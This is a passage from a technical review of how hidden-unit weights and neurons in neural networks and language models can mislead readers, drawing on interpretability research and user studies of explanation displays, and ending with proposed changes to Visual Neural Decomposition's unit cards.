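Research on depression offers a closer parallel to a hidden unit, because a person counts as depressed when the sum of their symptom scores passes a cutoff. If researchers study only people above the cutoff, correlations between symptoms become weaker and can turn negative. *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample* gives collider bias as the likely reason the results of such analyses depend so heavily on how many non-depressed people take part.

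Not every kind of selection has this effect. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, describe the chance that an item with values X and Y enters the sample by

log P(selected) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

In a linear regression of Y on X with normally distributed errors, selection changes the slope by δ₃ times the error variance. If δ₃ is 0, the slope stays the same, even though both X and Y affect who is selected.

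Weighting items by a unit's output is equivalent to selecting them with probability proportional to that output. Far below its threshold, a sigmoid is almost exactly exponential, so the logarithm of its output is close to a weighted sum of the inputs and δ₃ is close to 0. A sharp threshold behaves very differently. For the ReLU unit max(0, A + B − 1), weighting by output gives A and B a correlation of −1/3, compared with −1/2 when all active items count equally.

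The contribution score in Visual Neural Decomposition depends on the prediction, and so on inputs that the unit ignores. Suppose one unit outputs A, another outputs B, and the prediction is A + B. Before rescaling, the first unit's score is A × A/(A + B), which falls as B rises. If each item is weighted by this score, the average of B drops from 0.50 to 0.42. An analyst could mistake low B for part of the pattern behind high targets, although the prediction rises with B.

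If the predictions are accurate, favoring items with high predictions also favors items with high targets. This narrows the range of the target, which tends to weaken its correlations. For example, when the target is A + B, keeping only items with a target above 1 lowers the correlation between A and the target from 0.71 to 0.50.

Selection may also explain a detail in the car data. Knittel and colleagues observe that, on one card, cars with large engines generally have short acceleration times, but some cars with very large engines have only average times. The unit has a positive weight on engine displacement and a negative one on acceleration time, so a car with an average time needs a larger engine to appear on the card. Selection alone could produce these exceptions, but it explains the general pattern poorly. When two inputs have weights of opposite sign, selection pushes the correlation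 between them upward, and here the correlation is negative.

### A different linear model in each region

ReLU units make it possible to state exactly how an input's effect differs between subgroups. Items that activate the same set of units lie in one region of the input space, where the network is a linear model. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that even a deep ReLU network is equivalent to a finite set of linear models, each applying in its own region. To find a region's coefficients, one multiplies the weights along each active path from input to output, as *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes, and adds up the products for each input.

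The network for the 200-item table has two regions if A and B can take any value between 0 and 1:

| Region | Active units | Prediction | Local slope for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B below 1 | max(0, A), max(0, B) | 0.5 − 0.3A − 0.3B | −0.3 |
| A + B above 1 | the same two and max(0, A + B − 1) | −0.4 + 0.6A + 0.6B | +0.6 |

The slope changes at the boundary by 0.9, which is A's path weight through the joint unit. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) proves more generally that the linear functions in two neighboring regions differ by a single unit's term.

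In a network with one hidden layer, a path weight is therefore the change in slope when a unit becomes active, not the slope itself. If the joint unit had an output weight of 0.2 instead of 0.9, the slope for A above the boundary would be −0.1. The path weight would be positive, but the prediction would fall as A rises, even among the cases where the unit is active.

The overall trend depends on how the data are spread across the regions. If A and B are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best-fitting straight line for the original network's prediction has a slope of +0.15 for A. In the 200-item table, the slope for the same network is −0.12.

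In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) use the slopes in each region to explain individual predictions. Each weight in their Bayesian neural networks has a probability distribution instead of a single value, so each slope has a range of uncertainty. The training method also removes most of the weights.

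One of these networks predicts the number of rings on the shell of an abalone, a sea snail whose rings indicate its age. Høyheim and colleagues explained the predictions for three animals, with 8, 10 and 11 rings. The slope for shucked weight, the weight of the meat without the shell, differed for each animal, which the researchers attribute to different active paths. By contrast, a network trained on a simple linear problem gave the same slopes for all three items they examined.

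The abalone result shows that one number can't describe the effect of shucked weight on every prediction. It is weaker evidence that the effect changes sign, because Høyheim and colleagues report only that the slopes differ, and an input can have a much stronger effect in one region than in another without reversing direction.

### When a unit's sign holds for all the data

If every active path weight for an input has the same sign, that sign shows the direction of the input's effect in every region. The local slope is the sum of these path weights, so it can't have the opposite sign. The same holds for sigmoid units. A sigmoid never falls as its weighted sum rises, so no unit's contribution moves in the opposite direction to the others. In a deeper network, the condition applies to the product of all the weights along each path.

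Checking this requires the weights of all the units. The cards in Visual Neural Decomposition aren't enough, because an input could have a positive weight on every card and still lower some predictions through a unit without a card.

A monotone network is one whose prediction never falls, or never rises, as a given input increases and the others stay fixed. One way to build such a network is to allow only non-negative weights along every path from that input. All its path weights then share one sign, so a reader can trust the sign of each unit. But a network can be monotone without meeting this condition. For x between −1 and 1,

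max(0, x + 1) − 0.5 max(0, x)

has a slope of 1 on the left half and 0.5 on the right. The prediction always rises with x, although the right-hand unit has a path weight of −0.5. Monotonicity alone guarantees the direction of the whole model's response, not the sign of every unit.

An additive model's prediction is a sum of functions of one input each, so changing an input from one given value to another has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. The sign of that effect therefore can't reverse between subgroups just because they differ in the other inputs. It can still reverse along the input's own range. For example, the network for |x| is additive, but its slope changes sign at 0. Additivity guarantees a single sign only if the input's function never changes direction, as in a linear model or when all the path weights for that input share a sign.

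These conditions concern what happens when the other inputs stay fixed. The overall correlation also depends on the distribution of the data. If the prediction never falls as an input rises with the others fixed, and that input is independent of all the others, then the average prediction never falls as the input rises either. The overall correlation between the input and the prediction therefore can't be negative. The correlation with the target has the same sign if the errors are small enough.

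This guarantee does not hold without independence. The earlier model y = x₁ − 0.5x₂ is additive and monotone, yet x₂ had a positive overall correlation with y.

The inputs don't always have to be independent. If they are jointly normal, the overall correlation can't be negative as long as the prediction never falls as any input rises and no two inputs are negatively correlated. Every term in the covariance formula from Stein's lemma is then zero or positive.

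## Reading weights and neurons in language models

An analyst can check every path weight in a small network, but a language model can have billions of weights. Its components also pass information through a shared channel with too few dimensions to keep their signals separate, so some of its weights are large only because those signals overlap.

### From path weights to virtual weights

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with one layer of hidden units, processes each token separately. Arora and colleagues define the residual stream as the running sum of the attention and MLP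 outputs. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and raising a token's logit raises its probability.

The hidden units of the MLPs are the model's neurons. Each neuron reads the residual stream through its input weights, multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation, and adds the result back to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The output vector serves as the neuron's output weight, with one entry for each dimension of the stream.

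Many researchers study learned features instead of neurons. One way to find features is to train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP but has many more hidden units, only a few of which are active at a time. These hidden units are the features. Like neurons, they have input and output vectors, but they are often easier to describe.

Two components can affect each other through the residual stream even if no single matrix connects them. The **virtual weight** between them is

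V = Σₖ oₖrₖ

where o is the output vector of the source, r is the input vector of the target, and k runs over the dimensions of the stream. A source with activation a adds aV to the target's weighted sum. If the target is a logit, r is the vector with which the model reads that token's score from the stream. A virtual weight adds up many products, whereas a path weight is just one. Neither depends on the data.

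### Why unused connections can be large

A two-dimensional space has at most two mutually perpendicular directions. Suppose a model represents three features in it, spaced 120 degrees apart, and each feature reads and writes along its own direction with vectors of length 1. Every pair then has a virtual weight of −0.5, even if the features are unrelated. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. An **interference weight** is a virtual weight that results from superposition and is useless or harmful.

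More dimensions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a virtual weight of about 1/√256, or 0.06. But if 4,096 sources connect to one target, the largest of their weights will be about 0.2 by chance.

Training does little to remove a weight between two features that are never active together. Suppose one feature responds to French text and another to Java code. Whenever the French feature is active, the Java feature is far below its threshold, so a small change in the weight between them doesn't affect the prediction. Training also can't adjust that weight independently, because changing either feature's vector alters thousands of other virtual weights.

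### Weighting a connection by the data

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Most pairs of features were therefore rarely active together, and the raw virtual weights between features were hard to interpret.

The group mainly avoided this problem by tracing one prompt at a time. In these traces, a connection's strength is the source's activation times the virtual weight, so inactive sources drop out. Like a contribution, this explains only one prediction. To describe connections across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues used two scores that multiply the virtual weight by an average over the data:

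ERA = V · E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)]

TWERA = V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target, and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average amount that the source adds to the target, counting tokens where the target is inactive as 0. TWERA, the target-weighted version, weights each token in the average by the target's activation. A rarely active target has a low ERA from every source, but its rarity doesn't lower its TWERA.

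An invented example shows what the scores keep and remove. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the target feature should respond to "bank" in the financial sense. Its activation is the sum of its inputs minus 2, or 0 if the result is negative. The word "bank" appears 30 times, 20 times about rivers and 10 times about finance. The target is active for the 10 financial uses, with an activation of 2 for the two that also mention money and 1 for the other eight.

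| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activation when active | Tokens where active | Tokens where the target is active too | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | +1 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| Money | +0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| Active for every token | +0.05 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| Chess | +2 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivers | −2 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

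Both scores correctly remove the chess feature, which has the largest positive weight but never activates the target. They also rank the always-active feature above the money feature, although a feature that is active for every token can't explain why the target responds to some tokens and not others. Both scores are 0 for the river feature, even though the target would respond to all 30 uses of "bank" without it.

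Ameisen and colleagues report both of these weaknesses. In an example about the names of games, TWERA kept a connection with a feature for Ultimate frisbee and removed many unrelated concepts. But it also gave high scores to many extremely small virtual weights, so it depends heavily on which features are active together and does more than remove interference.

TWERA also works poorly for inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress features for "can't answer", which helps explain why the model answers some questions and declines others. The better the suppression works, the less often the two kinds of features are active together, so any score based on joint activity will tend to miss the connection.

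Another way to reduce interference is to look at a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems and kept only the features that were active for at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 directly promoted answers ending in 5. These connections show how the features interact in addition, but the features may have other functions in other text.

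### Interference in a one-layer model

Neither score shows whether a connection improves the model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer they trained on English text and computer code. The model has 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream.

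Turner and colleagues replaced the neurons of the 2.9-million-parameter model with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, text positions, features and logits. There are about 331 million of these weights, because every pair has its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream. The model has no normalization step, so each virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded version makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

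One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to the logits, and each gives its highest score to a different wrong token: "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score, so looking only at the top choice of one path would give the wrong prediction.

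The largest positive direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one for "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. As long as "utions" appears elsewhere in the text, its overall correlation with a preceding "IN" is therefore slightly negative.

Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify such weights. **Effectiveness** is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predicted probabilities. **Helpfulness** is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove the weight. The loss for one token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A weight with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse.

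For a weight w that runs from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, the two measures are

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the correct token)]

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is close to 0 when the token is very unlikely, so even a large weight can have almost no effect. The helpfulness formula has a positive weight's benefit in its right-hand term, which applies only when j is the correct token. If that never happens, as with "utions" after "IN", a positive weight can only do harm.

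Two invented weights show how different the results can be. Both start from a token that has an activation of 1 when it is present, and the averages cover only those occasions:

| | Weight of 3 to a token that never follows | Weight of 1 to a token that follows 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to the token | 0.000001 | 0.2 |
| Effectiveness (nats) | 0.0000045 | 0.08 |
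| Helpfulness (nats) | −0.00000095 | +0.065 |

The real weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top tokens were plausible continuations in capitals.

Sorting weights by effectiveness doesn't separate out every harmful one. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down the list, but harmful weights were still mixed in with helpful ones near the top. In a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective ones were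 all helpful.

Large virtual weights can also be informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights on tokens such as "European" and "fran". These weights were helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changed the list. Turner and colleagues conclude that virtual weights aren't inherently misleading, but that the largest ones may not be the most useful.

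### A feature that responds to inputs with negative weights

Another feature in the same model responds strongly to newlines, the tokens that end a line, and weakly to some other whitespace tokens, such as spaces. Its 50 strongest activations are all in blocks of code that declare one item after another. But the newline token has only a small positive direct weight, and other whitespace tokens have the most negative direct weights. The largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature depends on where a token appears.

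This reading is wrong because position affects the feature through two paths whose contributions almost cancel. When the input through the direct path rises by 1, the input through attention falls by about 0.99 on average. The sum of the two inputs is nearly constant and never supplies more than about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

The feature gets its main signal through attention, from earlier tokens such as "public" that are typical of code. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input. The negative direct weights then cancel much of it for the other whitespace tokens, so the feature responds mostly to newlines. An example with invented numbers, in which the feature outputs the sum of its inputs if that is above 3 and 0 otherwise, shows how this works:

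| Current token | Input through attention | Direct weight | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 10 | +0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Other whitespace | 10 | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Other whitespace has a weight of −6 but activates the feature more than an ordinary word does, because whitespace comes with a strong input from attention and the negative weight corrects for only part of it. The same thing happens with correlated inputs in a linear model.

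Both measures rank the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight among the most important. This helps an analyst find the right connections, but the signs of those weights can still differ from the feature's overall response. Without the weight of −6, the feature would respond to whitespace as strongly as to newlines, so the weight is useful even though its sign is opposite to that of the association.

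### How many weights the model can lose

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a network small enough to read directly. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
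| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing weights in order of size, smallest first, worked far worse, which confirms that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. But even with 85% of its virtual weights removed, the expanded model still has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues cut the number of virtual weights to roughly the original model's parameter count, the expanded model's predictions became much worse.

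A better measure might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness on average, but 2.4% of the weights supplied 90% of the sample's total positive helpfulness. That share would still be about 8 million weights in the whole model, and measuring helpfulness to find them would take a lot of computation. Turner and colleagues think a different choice of components is more promising than a better way to filter weights.

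Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims mainly for such a complete description. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has moved towards research that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behavior that a model doesn't put into words.

### One neuron on several data sets

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most, instead of at its weights. This takes the data into account, but the interpretation then depends on which data they choose.

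Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four data sets and listed the ten sentences from each data set that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters took objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

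To find out how common this was, two people examined each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random combination of neurons or a random draw:

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A single neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random combination of neurons | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four data sets. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a specific function.

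Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The data sets cover such different kinds of text that a simple classifier could use BERT's representations to tell them apart. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. And people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One person found patterns in 56% of cases, and another found more patterns than there were lists.

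Some relationships between neurons and words did hold across data sets. The researchers sorted sentences into five bins by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from bin to bin. Within a single data set, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four data sets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

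The direction of a trend could also reverse between data sets. Of all pairs, 7.4% showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, 5.9% in the same direction and 1.5% in opposite directions. In the opposite cases, a word became more common as the neuron's activation rose in one data set and less common in the other. An analyst with only one data set could not detect this.

### Which neurons, and with which sign

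The "neurons" in the BERT study were the 768 numbers in the final layer's representation of a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. They were not hidden units. Arora and colleagues found that this kind of difference matters when they studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after "The parents". Describing the choice with the activations of MLP hidden units took about a hundredth as many components as describing it with the numbers in the MLPs' outputs.

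They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages the model to give individual units a meaning. Nothing similar happens to the individual numbers in the output. Using an improved method for choosing neurons, the group needed about 200 hidden units to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb form almost perfectly, with all other neurons fixed at their average values.

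Hidden units in recent language models have a complication of their own. Many of these models, including Llama, use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The function SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z) is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The left-hand factor, the gate, determines how strongly the neuron responds, and u · x usually determines the sign. Unlike a ReLU or sigmoid unit, a gated neuron can have a large negative activation.

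In such a neuron, the sign of an input weight doesn't by itself determine whether increasing the input raises or lowers the activation. Suppose an input has a weight of +1 in g and 0 in u, and raising it by 1 increases g · x from 2 to 3. If u · x is +1, the activation rises from 1.76 to 2.86. If u · x is −1, the activation falls from −1.76 to −2.86.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John", both when the text calls for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it calls for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Anyone who read the output vector as stored would wrongly conclude that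 the neuron suppresses "John".

### The case for neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the common view of neurons as too hard to interpret was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

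Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began with one idea and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

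As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak activations matter. They used another Qwen model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those neurons to 0 raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a separate model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons combine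 unrelated meanings.

The evidence for these neuron descriptions is strongest for high activations, which also affect the model most. The descriptions are therefore useful for understanding the cases where a neuron is strongly active, but less informative about the many tokens for which it is only slightly active.

The loss result also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore have clearer neurons and still be harder to understand as a whole.

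Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text and still make one clear contribution each time, as the "John" neuron does.

### Whether clearer neurons close the gap

Neurons that each represent a single concept remove one source of error in reading weights. If a unit combines several unrelated concepts, an analyst who names it after one of them will misread its weights. The inputs that activate a single-concept unit are also easier to describe, so an analyst is less likely to draw conclusions from its weights about other data.

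The other causes of disagreement remain even when every unit's role is clear. In the two-unit network for |x|, each unit has a single role, yet neither path weight matches the overall correlation. In the one-layer language model, "IN" and "utions" are tokens, so we know what they represent, but the weight between them is still interference. The newline feature also has a clear role, but it needs negative weights on tokens it sometimes responds to.

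Language models also spread their computation over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. One neuron can clearly promote an answer while the combined effect of others outweighs it, as happened with the three paths for the token after "IN".

However, the best 2026 evidence doesn't depend on reading weights. Arora and colleagues measured how groups of neurons affect the output, and Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. Such experiments can show what a neuron does in the model even when its weights are misleading.

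Reading a language model's weights and neurons doesn't show which relationships hold in the training text. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report is for predicting when a neuron is active. A neuron whose activity is predicted that accurately could still promote a word that rarely comes next, if other neurons reliably cancel its effect.

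## What readers infer from displays of single units

A weight that disagrees with the overall correlation does harm only if someone draws the wrong conclusion from it. Nobody appears to have tested how well people read unit cards, so the closest evidence comes from studies of input attributions. These are signed numbers that show how much each input raised or lowered one prediction. Like a unit's weights, they can be correct for part of the data and wrong for the rest.

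### From one prediction to the whole model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people overestimate what they learn from such displays. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use the knowledge. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI. They played private lenders on a loan platform and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Red shading marked the values that raised a prediction above the average risk of 32%, and blue marked those that lowered it. In one request, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

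Participants explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, and answered eight questions about what it would predict. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 along the way.

| | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after exploring the table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Average rating after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| People whose rating fell between the two | 63% | 72% |
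| Correct answers out of 8 (1.86 expected from guessing) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Every participant saw the shading before taking the test, so the study doesn't show whether the shading helped or hurt. It does show that participants were more confident than their answers justified. Six participants also thought aloud as they worked. All six noticed that inputs interact, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that an input's effect always runs in one direction, and called the model illogical when they found exceptions. Someone who assumed this and saw the |x| network only at positive x would expect its prediction to keep falling as x dropped below 0.

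Displays that are easy to read may be the most likely to mislead. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that it left open. They understood importance scores and plots of the model's decision regions best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from these two kinds most often. People who did so were more confident than those who recognized the limits. Participants made mistakes both when generalizing from single predictions to the whole model and when reasoning from the whole model to single predictions.

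Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi later interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning (*Explanation Navigator*, 2026). One display was a set of effect curves, which plot how one applicant's predicted score for a credit card increase would change with each input. All nine assumed that the trends would hold for other applicants. All nine also took a curve's shape or steepness as a measure of how important the input had been to the current prediction, which the curves don't show.

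### From the model to the world

In the same interviews, four of the nine participants made the causal mistake of treating the sign and size of an input's contribution as a guide to how changing that input would affect the score. One reasoned that because three inputs had contributed negatively, their values must be low and needed to go up.

The |x| network shows that an input's negative contribution doesn't mean raising the input would raise the prediction. The network's average prediction is 0.5. At x = −0.2 the prediction is 0.2, so x contributes −0.3 compared with the average. Raising x to 0 would lower the prediction further, to 0. A small change in x would raise the prediction only if it lowered x.

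Professionals make related mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools to examine a model that predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. They had built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed. One participant saw that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, didn't know why, and decided it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

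The group then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on plots for single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for plots of the whole model. Around half didn't understand the axes at all, and often thought the scores were the true targets or the model's predictions. Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One decided the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit.

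About half of the survey participants saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs looked most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for use. People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more cautious about using the model.

### What may apply to hidden units

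All these studies tested displays of inputs, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how often people misread a hidden unit. But the tendency to answer a question when the display lacks the necessary information probably extends to hidden units, since it appeared with several kinds of display and among both professionals and untrained people.

Hidden-unit cards could make this mistake more or less common. A card covers many data items and shows their true targets, so an analyst can check a conclusion against more evidence than someone who sees a single prediction. But the analyst also has to account for the output weight and all the other units.

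Lists of the examples that most activate a unit carry a similar risk. In the BERT study described earlier, people found patterns in such lists as often for random combinations of neurons as for single neurons.

### Corrections that researchers have tested

Making a display interactive doesn't seem to be enough. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same kind of income data. One group had a standard programming setup without interpretability tools, two had static plots, and two had interactive tools.

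| | No interpretability tools | Static plots (two groups) | Interactive tools (two groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 42% and 44% | 41% and 42% |
| Average time | 19.7 minutes | 3.9 and 4.6 minutes | 3.3 and 4.6 minutes |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.3 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 4.7 |

People with tools often chose a wrong answer that looked obvious from the plot. One question showed the contributions to a prediction and asked what the model had predicted. The positive bars added up to more than the large negative bar for the intercept, the model's starting value. A tempting wrong answer was that the model predicted a low income because of that negative bar. Reading one hidden unit without the others is the same kind of mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether the plots misled people or whether people with plots stopped looking sooner.

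Adding more displays has had mixed results. When Xuan and colleagues showed nine interview participants all the explanations side by side, the participants tended to rely on a favorite and treat agreement with the others as confirmation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that adding an explanation of the whole model improved understanding in some studies but only added work in others. It helped more when the data's link to the prediction was hard to see than when people could check the text themselves. Hidden-unit cards are closer to the first case. But in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessing explanations under the EU's data protection law found a plot summarizing the whole model misleading and said consumers would struggle to understand it.

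A more accurate display doesn't necessarily lead readers to better inferences. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of heatmaps for time series, found that differences in the heatmaps' correctness did not always change how well people predicted the model's behavior.

Two other approaches look more promising. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, seeing their own test results made people less overconfident, although nobody retested their understanding afterward. The second approach is Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that Xuan and colleagues designed after their interviews. When someone asks a question that the current display can't answer, the chatbot explains why and provides a display that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognize unsupported conclusions, for both importance scores and effect curves.

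Xuan and colleagues cite research on misconceptions in which people revised a false belief more successfully when the correction came with an explanation than when they only learned that the belief was wrong. A general warning that a unit's pattern may not hold overall, like the one Knittel and colleagues give, is therefore probably less effective than a warning with the overall figure beside it.

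### Proposed changes to the cards

Four choices in how Visual Neural Decomposition is designed and described make readers more likely to draw a wrong conclusion. The changes suggested here follow from how the cards work, but nobody appears to have tested them on a hidden-unit display.

Calling a weight a "correlation" is ambiguous, because readers can take it to mean a correlation with the target rather than with the unit's output. A display could instead say "raises this unit's output" and print the overall correlation with the target separately, next to the share of the data that the unit covers.

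An input can rank high on a card only because its average is high. Using the standard deviation instead of the average in the ranking would fix this. If the nearly constant input with a weight of +5 in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.02, its score would fall from 4.5 to 0.1, below that of an input with a weight of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Reverse-coding an input would also no longer change its rank. The list would still show only which inputs drive the unit, so it should be labeled that way.

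Sizes are also hard to compare between cards, because the system rescales each unit's contribution score to a maximum of 1. A unit that adds at most 0.1 to any prediction can look as strong as one that adds up to 1. In the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, many participants overlooked differences in scale between plots and misjudged the inputs' contributions. Each card should also show the largest amount its unit adds to a prediction.

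A card leaves out the items its unit doesn't cover, and analysts have to fade them in. Showing those items faintly from the start would make the comparison automatic. The system also has a filter that searches the whole data set, but analysts choose its ranges from the card. If the target is |x|, for example, the card for max(0, x) would suggest looking at x above 0.5. Every item in that range has a target above 0.5, which seems to confirm the card, but the target is also above 0.5 for every item with x below −0.5.

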